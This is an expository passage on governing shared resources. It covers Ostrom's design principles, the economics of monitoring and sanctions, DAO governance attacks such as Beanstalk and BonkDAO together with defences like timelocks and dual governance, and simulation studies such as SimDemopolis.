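Besides auditing its officers, a group has to deal with ordinary members who break the rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the book that contains the Alanya case, Ostrom compared communities that had managed a shared resource for a long time, some for centuries, with others that had failed. She identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to share.

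1. Members know who may use the resource and where its limits are.
2. Rules about taking and contributing suit local conditions and each other.
3. Most people affected by the operational rules can help to change them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. People who break a rule face graduated sanctions, which depend on how serious the offence is and on its context.
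6. Members and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the members' right to make their own arrangements.
8. In larger systems, smaller organisations do these jobs within larger ones.

A well-designed rule can make monitoring almost effortless. When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next in line makes sure the current user stops on time, and the current user makes sure the next doesn't start early. At Alanya, a fisher who finds somebody else at his site knows at once that someone has broken the rule.

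Other communities pay for monitoring. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for putting too many cows on the common pasture kept half of each fine. Some Japanese villages employed "detectives" to patrol the common land, and considered it proper for the detectives to demand cash and sake from people they caught.

Ostrom was struck by how small the first penalties often were. A farmer may break a rule by mistake or because his crop is dying, and a heavy fine could turn him against the arrangement. A light fine shows him that the monitors noticed, and shows everyone else that they are not the only ones obeying. Ostrom adopted Levi's term "quasi-voluntary" for this kind of compliance, in which people obey as long as they believe most others do.

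Suppose the cooperative fines a member 2 units the first time he holds back, 10 the second time and 30 after that. Holding back gains him 9.7 units, so a selfish member who knows he will be caught would still do it once. If all 100 members did so in the same round, each would end with 8 units instead of 30. Graduated sanctions therefore suit groups in which most people already want to cooperate. They also need good monitoring, because if the monitors catch only half the offenders, the second fine has to exceed 19.4 units to deter a selfish member.

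The main test of the principles is *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), in which Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás analysed 91 studies. They found the principles well supported, but split three of them in two. The first, for instance, became one principle about who the users are and another about where the resource ends. They also discussed critics who thought the list left out important conditions or worried that officials would use it as a blueprint. Because the studies were not experiments, they can't rule out that villages that cooperate well for other reasons also find it easier to monitor their members and settle disputes. A fishery where neighbours can see each other's boats may also be a poor guide to an online group whose members use pseudonyms.

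### Why punishing free riders is also a collective action problem

If one member of the cooperative holds back 10 units, the pool loses 30, and each of the other 99 members loses 0.3. Suppose a neighbour could get him to contribute by spending 1 unit of her time on an unpleasant conversation. The 99 members would gain 29.7 units in total, but her share would be only 0.3. She would do better to leave the job to somebody else, and if every member reasons this way, no one will enforce the rule.

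Some people punish others even when they gain nothing by it. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put students in groups of four that changed after every round, so a student who paid to punish someone could not benefit from that person's later behaviour. Many still paid, and contributions rose. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment in cities around the world, and in some of them participants often punished people who had contributed more than they had. A group that leaves enforcement to angry volunteers may therefore drive out its most generous members.

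Paying enforcers solves the first problem. If the cooperative pays a guard 50 units a round, each member loses half a unit, far less than the 20 units each gains when everybody contributes. But the group has to collect the guard's wages before it has a guard to enforce payment.

### Getting enough members to join at the start

Anagnou, Salge and Lewis (2025) modelled this difficulty in *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem*. Each of 20 members can hold back, contribute 1 unit, or contribute and also monitor the others. Monitoring costs 0.5 units. The monitors share a fifth of the pool, and everyone shares the rest. A member who holds back expects a punishment worth five times the proportion of members who monitor. Members gradually copy whichever behaviour pays best.

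The formulas show why the arrangement can last once it exists. Because contributing uses up 1 unit, members do better by contributing than by free riding only when more than a fifth of the group are monitors. Members who also monitor do better than those who only contribute, as long as monitors make up less than 40 per cent of all contributors, including the monitors themselves. The group can therefore keep enough monitors to deter free riders. If monitoring uses up 2.5 units instead, members benefit from doing it only while monitors make up less than 8 per cent of contributors, which is too few to deter anyone. In the simulation, cooperation collapses in almost every such case.

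Even when monitoring takes little effort, nobody wants to go first. Leaving aside the part of the pool that everyone gets, each member who contributes and monitors loses 1.3 units when nobody else contributes. If five members start together, a free rider expects to lose only 1.25 units to punishment, so the five are still worse off than the free rider. If six start together, a free rider expects to lose 1.5 units, and the others begin to join.

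Cooperation is easier to start when members overestimate the risk of punishment. If everyone thinks the risk is 50% higher than it is, four founders are enough, and if everyone underestimates it by a quarter, the group needs seven. Anagnou and colleagues also gave each member a different error, multiplying the expected punishment by a number between a quarter and four. This made cooperation easier to start, which surprised them because they regarded the errors as unbiased. But if half the multipliers are spread evenly between a quarter and one, and half between one and four, they average about 1.56, so overestimation may explain this result too. When the researchers instead added or subtracted fixed amounts, the group moved unpredictably in and out of cooperation.

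The model explains how enforcement can start but doesn't show that it is worth having. Its published formulas return the contributions to the members without multiplying them, so the group loses the cost of monitoring and would be better off if nobody contributed. In the cooperative, where the pool triples, the gains can cover the cost of enforcement. Anagnou and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that mistaken beliefs could lead people to join a corrupt institution whose monitors take the common resource. They suggest that members could then combine their estimates into a more accurate one and leave together.

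### When people join the strongest enforcer

In that model, a member can only join the one institution or stay out, but *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, 2026) lets members choose between two. Its 20 software agents play a game in which each has tokens that it can keep, give to another player or use to steal. The agents are modelled on how people play the same game. A wealthy player's tokens have more effect. An institution is an extra player that charges fees, punishes attacks on its members and hands out what it has left. It starts with nothing, so its power depends on who joins.

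In one experiment, simulated agents began with inequality similar to Great Britain's. One of the two institutions used a merit-based formula designed to reduce inequality, while the other returned money in proportion to the fees each member paid. Over 1,000 simulations, 39 per cent of agents supported the first and 35 per cent the second. But the second held 13.9 per cent of society's wealth on average, against 3.8 per cent for the first, because the rich preferred it. When the two came into conflict, the richer institution usually won, so the number of members was a misleading guide to which one had power.

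In another experiment, one of the two institutions attacked anyone who did not belong to it. It attracted 87 per cent of the agents, and its gentler rival 8 per cent. Once almost everyone had joined, the aggressive institution had few people left to rob, and society became much richer than it would have been with no institution. But the aggressive institution did not grow strong if another was already powerful enough to defend its members.

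Richards and colleagues assume that agents choose whatever makes them richest, and they don't claim that their simulation predicts real societies. Each institution follows a fixed script, with no officers who could steal from it or change its rules. The experiment can therefore show why people submit to a dangerous enforcer, but not what the enforcer's staff might do to them afterwards.

### Checking the enforcers

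How a group pays its guards affects how they abuse the job. If the cooperative's guard gets a fixed wage and catches someone who owes a fine of 10 units, any bribe below 10 leaves both better off. If he keeps half of each fine, as the official in Törbel did, he will refuse a bribe below 5. But he now earns more by accusing innocent people and earns nothing extra if everybody obeys.

Guards who belong to a faction may ignore their friends' offences and pursue their opponents without being bribed, much as Croatian Wikipedia's administrators blocked their critics. The cooperative could pay fines into the common pool and let an accused member appeal to people who had no part in the accusation. It could also draw two members by lot for each inspection and require both to sign the result. Both inspectors would belong to a bloc of 20 only about 4 per cent of the time, so the bloc could rarely count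 on clearing a guilty friend or convicting an innocent opponent. But at least one inspector would belong to the bloc in about 36 per cent of inspections, so the rules would also have to cover disagreements between the two.

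## Adding delays, vetoes and exits where votes can be bought

In the cooperative, a bloc has to recruit people because each member has one vote, but in a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, it can buy votes. A DAO uses programs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep in common, to manage its treasury and votes. Members hold tokens, which usually carry one vote each, and can trade them like shares. A proposal normally includes instructions for the programs, such as sending coins to a certain account. If the proposal gets enough votes, the programs carry out the instructions without anyone having to authorise them.

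DAOs allot votes by token because they usually cannot tell which accounts belong to the same person. Anyone can open any number of accounts, so one vote per account would let a single person vote thousands of times. Token voting also gives the most say to those who would lose the most if the project failed, which offers some protection as long as nobody can gain more by robbing the group than they would lose on their tokens.

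### Few holders vote, and a few of those decide

Most token holders abstain, according to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025). Many DAOs let them delegate their votes, which should raise turnout, but much of the voting power ends up with a handful of delegates. Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found that requiring holders to register their tokens or lock them up also concentrates power, although designers introduced these steps to improve security or participation. Small holders presumably have the least reason to take the trouble.

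*Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) cites a study by Feichtinger and colleagues in which fewer than ten participants controlled 17 of 21 governance systems. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports another analysis, of 872 DAOs. In 7.54 per cent of them, the developers, owners and other insiders had on average enough votes to decide alone. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that the largest voter at Uniswap, a token exchange, cast 46 per cent of the votes on average between September 2020 and April 2022, though concentration gradually fell during that time.

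A delegate with many votes may represent many holders, so these figures do not prove that anyone has captured these groups. Low turnout is the more immediate danger because it reduces the number of tokens an outsider has to buy to win a vote.

### How borrowed tokens emptied Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a price of one dollar. People who deposited tokens in its pool received votes at once. Ordinarily, nobody could carry out a proposal until voting had ended, but an emergency procedure allowed immediate execution of any proposal that was at least a day old and had two thirds of the votes.

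On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals, one to send the pool's funds to the attacker and the other to donate $250,000 in tokens to Ukraine. The next day, according to gmhacker.eth's reconstruction in *Hack Analysis*, the attacker took out flash loans of more than $1 billion. A borrower has to repay a flash loan within the same transaction, or the programs undo the whole transaction, so the lender risks almost nothing and asks for no security. In that one transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money, received more than two thirds of the votes, used the emergency procedure to take the funds, and repaid the loans, so nobody could respond after the votes changed hands.

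*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million. Reports of $181 million or more include Beanstalk's own coins, many of which the team later destroyed. Omniscia, which had audited Beanstalk, said the code in use differed from the code it had checked. The developers disputed Omniscia's account, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*.

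Beanstalk had a one-day delay, but it came before the attacker had the votes. Members who looked at the proposal that day would probably have seen little support for it. The ordinary procedure would have stopped the attack, because the attacker would have had to return the borrowed money before voting ended. As with the cooperative's expulsion clause, members had only as much protection as the easier route gave them.

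The team removed the voting programs. Its relaunch plan (Beanstalk Farms, 2022) put nine community members and contributors in charge of a shared wallet, with token holders voting separately on what the nine should do. The team also planned to borrow $77 million from the public to refill the pool, at interest starting at 500 per cent.

### The bloc that won a vote at Compound

Compound is a lending service whose members vote with a token called COMP. In May 2024, a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked it to invest 92,000 COMP for a year in goldCOMP, a fund that the group ran. Members objected to giving the group control of the money. In July, the Golden Boys returned with a "Trust Setup", a program that limited what they could do with the money. Tally's record of the vote, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), shows 118,530 votes for and 578,660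 against. The proposal also fell short of the 400,000 votes in favour that Compound required.

Voting closed on 23 July, and the next day the group submitted Proposal 289, which asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. The text preserved on Tally still described this as 5 per cent of the treasury's idle COMP, the same share the earlier proposal had given for 92,000. If 92,000 COMP was 5 per cent, 499,000 was about 27 per cent.

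On 28 July, Proposal 289 passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that the group had bought tokens on the open market. Only 57 addresses voted, according to ForkLog. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, which Compound paid for security advice, accused the group of bad faith. Humpy replied that talk of stealing was misleading because the Trust Setup would prevent anyone from taking the money for themselves.

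The limits only partly constrained the Golden Boys. They needed the members' permission to invest and again to withdraw, but Proposal 289 already gave them permission to invest. If the members had then allowed a withdrawal, the Golden Boys would still have had to start it.

Compound's programs delay carrying out a successful proposal. The Defiant reported that during this delay, Bryan Colligan of Compound's growth programme offered Humpy a deal. Compound would pay 30 per cent of its existing and future reserves to holders who locked up their COMP, and Humpy would cancel Proposal 289. Humpy accepted after the deadline, according to CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024). Compound's members, not the Golden Boys, were to control the new scheme. Tally lists Proposal 289 as cancelled.

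### Capture or ordinary politics?

CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024) defines a governance attack as acquiring enough votes in a DAO to manipulate it for personal gain. The Golden Boys wrote the grant proposal, gathered votes for it and would have run the fund. OpenZeppelin later listed the case among the governance attacks it had helped to prevent, though as Compound's paid adviser it was hardly neutral.

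In the bloc's defence, it published its proposal, paid the market price for tokens and won under rules that every buyer of COMP had accepted. Investors also buy shares in ordinary companies to change how those companies use their money. The bloc did not gain control of Compound's rules or offices, and its opponents lost by fewer than 50,000 votes when most holders did not vote.

The grant would have put common money in the hands of the people who voted for it, which is close to capture even if the fund had paid Compound a fair return. The settlement is much like a dividend, because it pays the same rate to all holders who lock up their tokens. But the bloc got it by threatening something worse, as Barry feared people would do with a veto. It seems fairer to call the whole affair an attempted capture that ended in a bargain than to call it a robbery.

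Insiders can also decide a vote on their own funding. In February 2026, Aave Labs, the company that develops the Aave lending service, asked Aave's DAO for about $51 million, or 31.5 per cent of the DAO's treasury, and promised to hand over all its revenue in return. Cryptoast's *Conflit chez Aave* reports that the request won a first, non-binding vote by 622,300 to 497,100. Marc Zeller, a leading opponent whose own organisation takes part in Aave's governance, calculated that it would have lost by 387,000 to 497,000 without the votes from addresses he linked to Aave Labs. A DAO could forbid people to vote on payments to themselves, but they could evade the ban by moving their tokens to new addresses that nobody can link to them.

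### What it costs to buy a decision

Suppose a DAO has a treasury of $20 million and 10 million tokens that trade at $5 each. The holders who usually vote own 800,000 tokens in total. An attacker can outvote them by buying slightly more than 800,000 tokens, which costs about $4 million if the purchases do not raise the price. Even if the tokens then become worthless, the attacker makes a profit of about $16 million by taking the whole treasury.

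An exit rule would let the other holders leave before the decision takes effect, each with a proportional share of the $20 million treasury. The attacker owns 8 per cent of the tokens and the others own 92 per cent. If the holders of a fraction x of the others' tokens leave, 20 − 18.4x million dollars remain in the treasury.

| Other holders' tokens that leave | What remains in the treasury | Attacker's profit or loss |
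|---|---|---|
| None | $20.0 million | +$16.0 million |
| Half | $10.8 million | +$6.8 million |
| Three quarters | $6.2 million | +$2.2 million |
| 87% | $4.0 million | about 0 |
| All | $1.6 million | −$2.4 million |

The right to leave makes the attack unprofitable only if the holders of about 87 per cent of the other tokens use it, but in this group only 8 per cent usually vote. Higher turnout would also help. If holders usually voted with 4 million tokens, outvoting them would cost as much as the treasury holds.

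An attack of similar proportions succeeded in July 2026 at BonkDAO, which is owned by holders of the memecoin BONK. On 30 June, someone proposed a new model of governance and included an instruction to send 4.43 trillion BONK from the treasury to the proposer's account. QuillAudits found that a separate wallet bought and borrowed tokens on 4 and 5 July until it had 882.1 billion votes, just above the quorum of 879.95 billion. Rekt's *BonkDAO* reports that seven wallets voted and about 18,000 members did not.

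The treasury lost about $21 million. QuillAudits estimates that the votes cost $4.4 million, while Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* cites a figure of $8 million from Chainalysis, a firm that traces blockchain payments. The lower figure fits better, because the attacker voted with a fifth as many tokens as the treasury lost. Protos also quotes an adviser to another crypto project who asked whether this was "just a functioning DAO". Even if its programs work perfectly, a DAO isn't protecting the common interest when anyone can take its treasury by briefly buying 1 per cent of its tokens.

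### Counting tokens held at an earlier date

A DAO can record everyone's balance at a fixed time and ignore tokens that people acquire later. As Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains, tokens that someone borrows for a single transaction then carry no votes. This rule would have stopped the Beanstalk attack without slowing down legitimate proposals.

Fixing the count on 30 June would also have upset the plan at BonkDAO, since the wallet acquired its tokens several days later. The attacker would have had to buy the tokens before making the proposal, then hold them through the vote at the risk that their price would fall. Compound's programs already count votes as they stood when voting opened, but this rule did not stop the bloc, which had its tokens by then.

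When votes are based on past balances, a holder can sell everything the day after balances are recorded and still vote on the treasury with no money at stake. The earlier the balances are recorded, the more voters will have already sold, and the more buyers will have money at stake but no vote.

### Waiting before a decision takes effect

A timelock is a program that holds a successful proposal for a set period before carrying it out. BonkDAO had none, and its treasury emptied in the same block of transactions in which voting closed. Compound's timelock gave the two sides time to negotiate.

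A delay helps only if someone notices the danger and can respond. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) describes a case from August 2026, when the exchange Binance reported that its monitoring had found a suspicious proposal against a DAO with a treasury of about $1.2 million, fewer than 48 hours before it could take effect. Two months earlier, outside researchers had raised the alarm about a proposal at Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments. Few members would have spotted the danger themselves. *Tornado Cash DAO faces 'malicious' governance attack, researchers warn* (Protos) reports that the proposal claimed to change the service's fees, but that one researcher said it would replace the address controlling the DAO with another that began with the same 15 characters.

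Attackers can also vote at the last moment, when opponents have no time to respond. In October 2026, a last-minute vote gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance's DAO before about $1 million in collateral moved, according to a researcher cited in EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026). Lido, described below, ends every vote with a phase in which holders can object to such surprises.

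Delays also slow down urgent repairs. A published repair may show attackers the flaw and give them days to exploit it before the repair takes effect. Groups therefore want an emergency procedure, but they have to keep it from becoming the easiest route for attackers, as it did at Beanstalk.

### Guardians who can act at once

Some DAOs appoint a small group to block dangerous decisions or make urgent repairs. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has a 12-member Security Council that can change the network's programs immediately if nine members sign.

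The council used this power in April 2026, after attackers had taken about $292 million from another project, Kelp DAO. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council froze 30,765 ether, Ethereum's currency, that the attacker held on Arbitrum. It briefly changed a program so that it could send a transaction in the attacker's name, moved the money out of the attacker's reach, and changed the program back. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the money.

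On Arbitrum's forum, many members thanked the council, but some pointed out that the same method could move anybody's money. They asked when the council may use it, who can request it and what would prevent abuse. Supporters replied that the thief would have escaped with the money if the council had waited for a full vote. Robby Greenfield called the freeze the right decision but wanted clear limits. He contrasted it with Aave, whose members could not change its risk settings fast enough during the same crisis.

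The council acted again in May, after someone had found a flaw that would have let anyone stop the network from carrying out constitutional proposals, such as upgrades. The Arbitrum Foundation records that the council heard of the flaw on 22 May and blocked it about 66 hours later. Any attempt to use the flaw would have had to wait seven days in a queue, which gave the council time to act.

Such a council is also worth capturing. Anyone who controls nine of its 12 members can rewrite the programs without buying a single token, and anyone who controls four can stop the council from acting in an emergency. Defenders can answer that nine known people are harder to corrupt secretly than an anonymous token market, and that token holders elect the council and can replace it. Elections are only a partial safeguard, because someone who buys enough tokens can elect friendly members, though this is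 slower and easier to notice.

A guardian who can only cancel proposals is less dangerous, since capturing the post does not give anyone the treasury. He could still demand payment for letting useful proposals through, or cancel a proposal to dismiss him. The founders should exempt his dismissal from the veto or let his powers expire. *Renewing the Community Multisig* (cylon and PGov, 2025) shows the second approach at Compound, where members approved a group with emergency powers for six months and then extended its mandate to the end of 2026.

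### Giving depositors a veto

Token holders often govern money that belongs to other people. Lido takes deposits of ether, uses them to help run the Ethereum network and passes on most of the earnings. Depositors receive a token called stETH, but holders of a different token, LDO, govern Lido's programs. Someone could therefore buy LDO to get at the depositors' money.

In 2025, LDO holders voted to adopt "dual governance". Under this system, only LDO holders can propose and approve changes, but stETH holders can object by depositing their tokens in a special account. According to Lido's *Dual Governance*, if objectors deposit 1 per cent of all stETH, decisions have to wait between 5 and 45 days, depending on the level of opposition. At 10 per cent, no decision can take effect until all the objectors have withdrawn their money, which Lido calls a "rage quit".

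Once the second threshold is reached, Lido delays the decision until the people in the withdrawal queue have left. Ethereum handles these withdrawals through a single queue, which can take weeks or months if many people leave together. Under an ordinary exit right with a fixed delay of three days, most depositors might still be waiting when a hostile decision took effect, as in the invented DAO where only half the tokens are withdrawn in time.

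A rival with 10 per cent of stETH could use this rule to paralyse Lido, but Lido's defenders can reply that the rival would have to leave to do so, and so could not keep up the blockade with the same money. According to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*, withdrawal claims in the account stay locked for a further 60 to 180 days after a rage quit. Smaller objectors risk much less, since they can take their tokens back after five hours. To stop them from delaying decisions indefinitely, Lido follows each period of objection with a "cooldown", during which pending decisions can take effect even if more than 1 per cent of stETH still opposes them.

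Depositors do not appear to have triggered either threshold yet, so nobody knows whether enough of them would read a hostile proposal and deposit their tokens in time. They also cannot pass a fix themselves if LDO holders refuse to act.

Cardano, another blockchain, divides power among elected representatives, a constitutional committee and the operators who run its computers. In 2026, a request for about $2 million to hold a conference won the committee's approval but failed among the representatives. They voted 135 to 61 in favour, but their votes are weighted by the tokens behind them, and supporters had 65.21 per cent, short of the required two thirds, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Cardano Summit vote fails*. The extra check let the smaller side decide an ordinary disagreement over spending.

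A chamber may also defend its own income. A package that would have cut the operators' minimum fee expired in September 2026 with only 34.5 per cent of their voting power in support. DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Review* records that someone then submitted the fee cut separately, in a form the operators cannot vote on. The founders of any second chamber have to decide which matters need its consent, and check that nobody can bypass that consent by splitting a proposal.

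### Leaving with a share or starting again

A DAO without outside depositors can let members leave with part of the treasury. This protects a minority without letting it stop everyone else, but the majority has to wait while people leave and may have less money for projects already under way. It works best for a treasury of coins, which is much easier to divide than equipment like the cooperative's boiler.

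Members also have to decide whether to leave. In the invented DAO, a token trades at $5 but entitles its holder to only $2 from the treasury. Someone who leaves gives up $3 if the attack then fails, so many might wait for others to stop it. If the price fell to $1.50, speculators could buy tokens just to leave with $2 for each, draining a treasury that nobody had attacked. In 2023, holders of more than half the tokens in Nouns DAO left with about $27 million. Some disliked how the group spent its money, and others had bought tokens for less than each token's share of the treasury.

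As a last resort, members can copy the project's software and start again without the attacker. In 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a blockchain for social media, which held many of its tokens. When exchanges also voted for his side with their customers' tokens, he replaced the people who ran the network. Within weeks, opponents launched a copy called Hive and gave everyone the same balance as before, except for Sun and some of his supporters.

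Copying a network needs no majority and makes the original less valuable to whoever bought control of it. But copying does not recover a stolen treasury, and it works only if users move too. Few readers of Croatian Wikipedia followed when its editors moved. The copy's organisers also decide whose balances to leave out, so they can exclude honest opponents along with an attacker.

### When nobody can meet the quorum

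Abracadabra, the DAO behind a stablecoin called Magic Internet Money, had a quorum of 3 billion votes in 2026 but only about 1 billion tokens, so no proposal could pass even if every holder supported it. The people who could have corrected the quorum had left, and the current managers said they could not reach them.

In October 2026, a proposal to close Abracadabra included a new quorum of 300 million votes for its own approval. Harrison (2026) reports in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* that two voters supplied 396 million votes. Of these, 296 million came from the project's own treasury and 100 million from the proposal's author, who had bought nearly all of his tokens, largely with treasury money. The voting website still listed the proposal as rejected, but the managers treated it as passed.

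They had a real deadlock to escape, like the 70 members with the faulty expulsion clause. But the 70 could show that everyone agreed, whereas here the people who wanted the change chose the threshold and used common money to meet it. A critic had called the first attempt, which failed in September, "treasury looting". The founders could have prevented part of this by setting the quorum as a share of all tokens in existence and barring the treasury from voting, just as company law commonly bars a company from voting shares it holds in itself.

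## Testing a set of rules in simulation before adopting it

A simulation lets founders see how a set of rules can fail before anyone's money depends on it. They write the rules as a program, write simple software agents to stand in for the members, and run the two together many times. They can then change one rule and rerun the simulation, which would be hard to do with a real cooperative.

### A state founded to avoid tyranny

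In *Demopolis* (2017), Ober, a historian of classical Athens, imagines a diverse group of ordinary people who want to found a state in a dangerous world. They want security, reasonable prosperity and no tyrant, but may agree on little else. Ober calls their state a "basic democracy", in which the citizens collectively hold legitimate authority. The founders leave questions of human rights, social justice and religion for later, because people can agree to live without a master long before they agree on what justice requires.

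The founders adopt rules on participation, legislation and entrenchment. The participation rule requires every citizen to share the work of government. The legislation rule sets out how citizens make further rules, with a majority vote when they disagree. The entrenchment rule forbids any later rule that would tend to make the state insecure, poor or autocratic. For example, a majority may not strip a minority of its citizenship.

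Ober describes Demopolis as an ideal type, a model that leaves out much of what real states contain so that a few features stand out. He intends its rules to withstand both outside shocks and capture by an elite. He also claims that basic democracy can be a self-reinforcing equilibrium, in which self-interested citizens have reason to follow the rules as long as others do. A programmer can test a claim like this by starting simulated agents under the rules and seeing whether they keep following them.

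Pitt and Ober (2018) turned the theory into simulation experiments in *Democracy by Design*. Pitt and Mertzani call the program SimDemopolis. Its agents belong to a social network and repeatedly play the same public goods game as the 100-member cooperative. They also sometimes make collective choices, such as who takes which role. As in Nomic, some rules are harder to change than others.

Pitt and Mertzani call the drift towards tyranny "entropic", meaning a gradual decline that seems inevitable. Each experiment tests one of Ober's rules against one form of that decline.

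### Sharing out the roles

The participation rule gives all citizens a duty to share "in one way or another" in making, judging and enforcing the rules. To make this exact enough to program, Pitt and Mertzani took it to mean an equal share of the roles and measured inequality with the Gini index. They ran 20 agents for 60 rounds in three networks, where any two agents had a 100, 25 or 15 per cent chance of being in contact. In the sparsest network, an agent has about three contacts on average. They call the outcome "quasi-stable", which presumably means that the roles kept circulating but nothing guaranteed that they would continue to.

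Their next experiment included agents that cheated by refusing roles or refusing to give them up. Other agents could bring small complaints against the cheaters. Pitt and Mertzani compared ten runs with this procedure and ten without it, recording how long agents stayed in their roles. They observed that extra contacts gave agents more opportunities to misbehave, but also made somebody more likely to notice.

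In the last participation experiment, the agent with the most contacts repeatedly made itself director and appointed its friends to the other roles. Pitt and Mertzani concluded that the participation rule alone could not prevent or correct this. The agents outside the clique needed contacts with one another to detect it. An agent with three contacts, none of whom holds a role, cannot tell whether it has been unlucky or a clique has taken over. It has much better evidence if it can share experiences with a dozen others who have never served. Croatian Wikipedia's critics had a similar problem with administrators who coordinated in private.

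This result is probably the most useful of the three for someone writing rules. A duty to share the roles does nothing by itself if one agent decides who gets them, and it gives the others no way to remove that agent.

### What the Gini index misses

The Gini index compares every pair of members. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers of terms that each of n members has served, and m is their average, then

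G = (the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2n²m),

where the sum counts each pair in both directions. G is 0 if everyone has served equally often and close to 1 if one member of a large group has served every term.

Suppose the cooperative has a committee of ten that changes every round, and compare four ways of filling it.

| Who fills the ten seats | Gini after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
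|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 members in a fixed rota | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten members drawn by lot each round | 0.9 | about 0.5 | about 0.17 |
| A bloc of 50 that takes turns and shuts out the rest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same ten members every time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

After one round, a perfect rota and a permanent oligarchy have the same index score. After ten rounds, a fair lottery and a bloc that has excluded half the membership score almost the same. Their scores eventually diverge, but only after the bloc has run the cooperative for a long time.

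The index also doesn't measure who the members are or what they do in office. It counts a term keeping the minutes the same as a term controlling the money, so a clique could hand out the dull jobs equally and keep the treasury. Pitt and Mertzani list the limitations of the Gini index, and of metrics in general, among the lessons of the experiment on cheating. A group that wants to detect a clique would do better to record who appointed whom, and to which post.

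### How likely detection has to be

In the legislation experiment, the citizens have delegated their authority to a representative, who can keep to the rules or break them. The citizens can then remove him or leave him in place. Pitt and Mertzani give the following payoffs.

| | Citizens remove him | Citizens keep him |
|---|---|---|
| He breaks the rules | He gets 0, they get 1 | He gets 5, they get 0 |
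| He complies | He gets −3, they get −3 | He gets 1, they get 2 |

If the citizens can see what the representative did, they will remove him if he broke the rules and keep him if he complied, because they gain by doing so. He can predict this, so he complies and gets 1 instead of 0.

If citizens can't see what their representative does, he does better by breaking the rules whether or not they keep him. He gets 5 instead of 1 if they keep him, and 0 instead of −3 if they remove him. Citizens who understand this will remove him, so he ends with 0 and they end with 1. Both sides would be better off if he were honest and they trusted him, but neither has any reason to act that way.

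Most groups are somewhere in between. Let d be the chance that citizens detect a violation and remove the representative, and suppose that they never remove an honest one. Pitt and Mertzani do not work out how high d has to be, but it follows from their payoffs. Breaking the rules brings the representative 5(1 − d) on average, while complying brings him 1. He therefore gains by breaking them if

5(1 − d) > 1, which means d < 0.8.

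If citizens caught three offenders in four, a selfish representative would still have a reason to cheat, because deterrence requires a detection rate of at least 0.8. Repeated checks, such as the votes Athens held on its officials ten times a year, make that threshold easier to reach. If each of ten independent checks has a 15 per cent chance of exposing an offence, the chance that at least one does is about 80 per cent.

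The threshold rises if citizens sometimes remove honest representatives. If they remove one in ten, complying is worth only 0.6 on average, and d has to reach 0.88. If they remove one in four, complying is worth nothing on average, and a representative has no reason to prefer it even when detection is certain. Citizens also lose by acting on weak suspicion, because removing a representative is the better choice for them only when they are more than five-sixths sure that he broke the rules. A recall that is easy to start may therefore do harm unless citizens also have good evidence.

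The payoffs also assume that a representative who gets caught must return everything he took. If he can keep even 1 unit, he does at least as well by cheating as by being honest, whatever the level of detection, so recovering stolen money may matter as much as catching the thief.

Over 60 simulated rounds, Pitt and Mertzani tracked the representative's probability of breaking the rules, the inequality of the agents' payoffs, and the share of yes votes. They title the result "Detection", which suggests that growing inequality alerted the agents to a bad representative. Inequality would not reveal a representative whose offences hurt everyone equally. They also concluded that a group should put its procedures for passing and repealing rules into rules that its leaders cannot change. Such "bright lines" restrain an autocrat, presumably because any breach is easy to see. In the game, they raise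 d.

### A majority of two

The entrenchment experiment removes the protection on citizenship to see what follows. Ober's founders would forbid a vote to take away a minority's citizenship, but in this version, which Pitt and Mertzani call "MalDemopolis", the citizenship rule is an ordinary rule that the agents can change. Every agent still wants to avoid tyranny, but each belongs to type A or type B, and the two types want different things. The agents first play a game over goods that favour one side, then an "elimination" game.

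With 50 agents of each type, the two sides won about equally often. With 51 of one type and 49 of the other, the larger side won 90 per cent of the time at a "quorum" of 0.6 and 95 per cent at a stricter quorum of 0.66.

Pitt and Mertzani do not define "quorum" in the lecture, and the founders of a real group would need to know what it means before drawing a lesson from these numbers. It may be the minimum attendance, the usual meaning, or a required share of the votes cast at meetings that some agents missed. It cannot mean that 60 per cent of all agents had to vote in favour while each type voted as a bloc, because 51 of the 100 agents would then never win.

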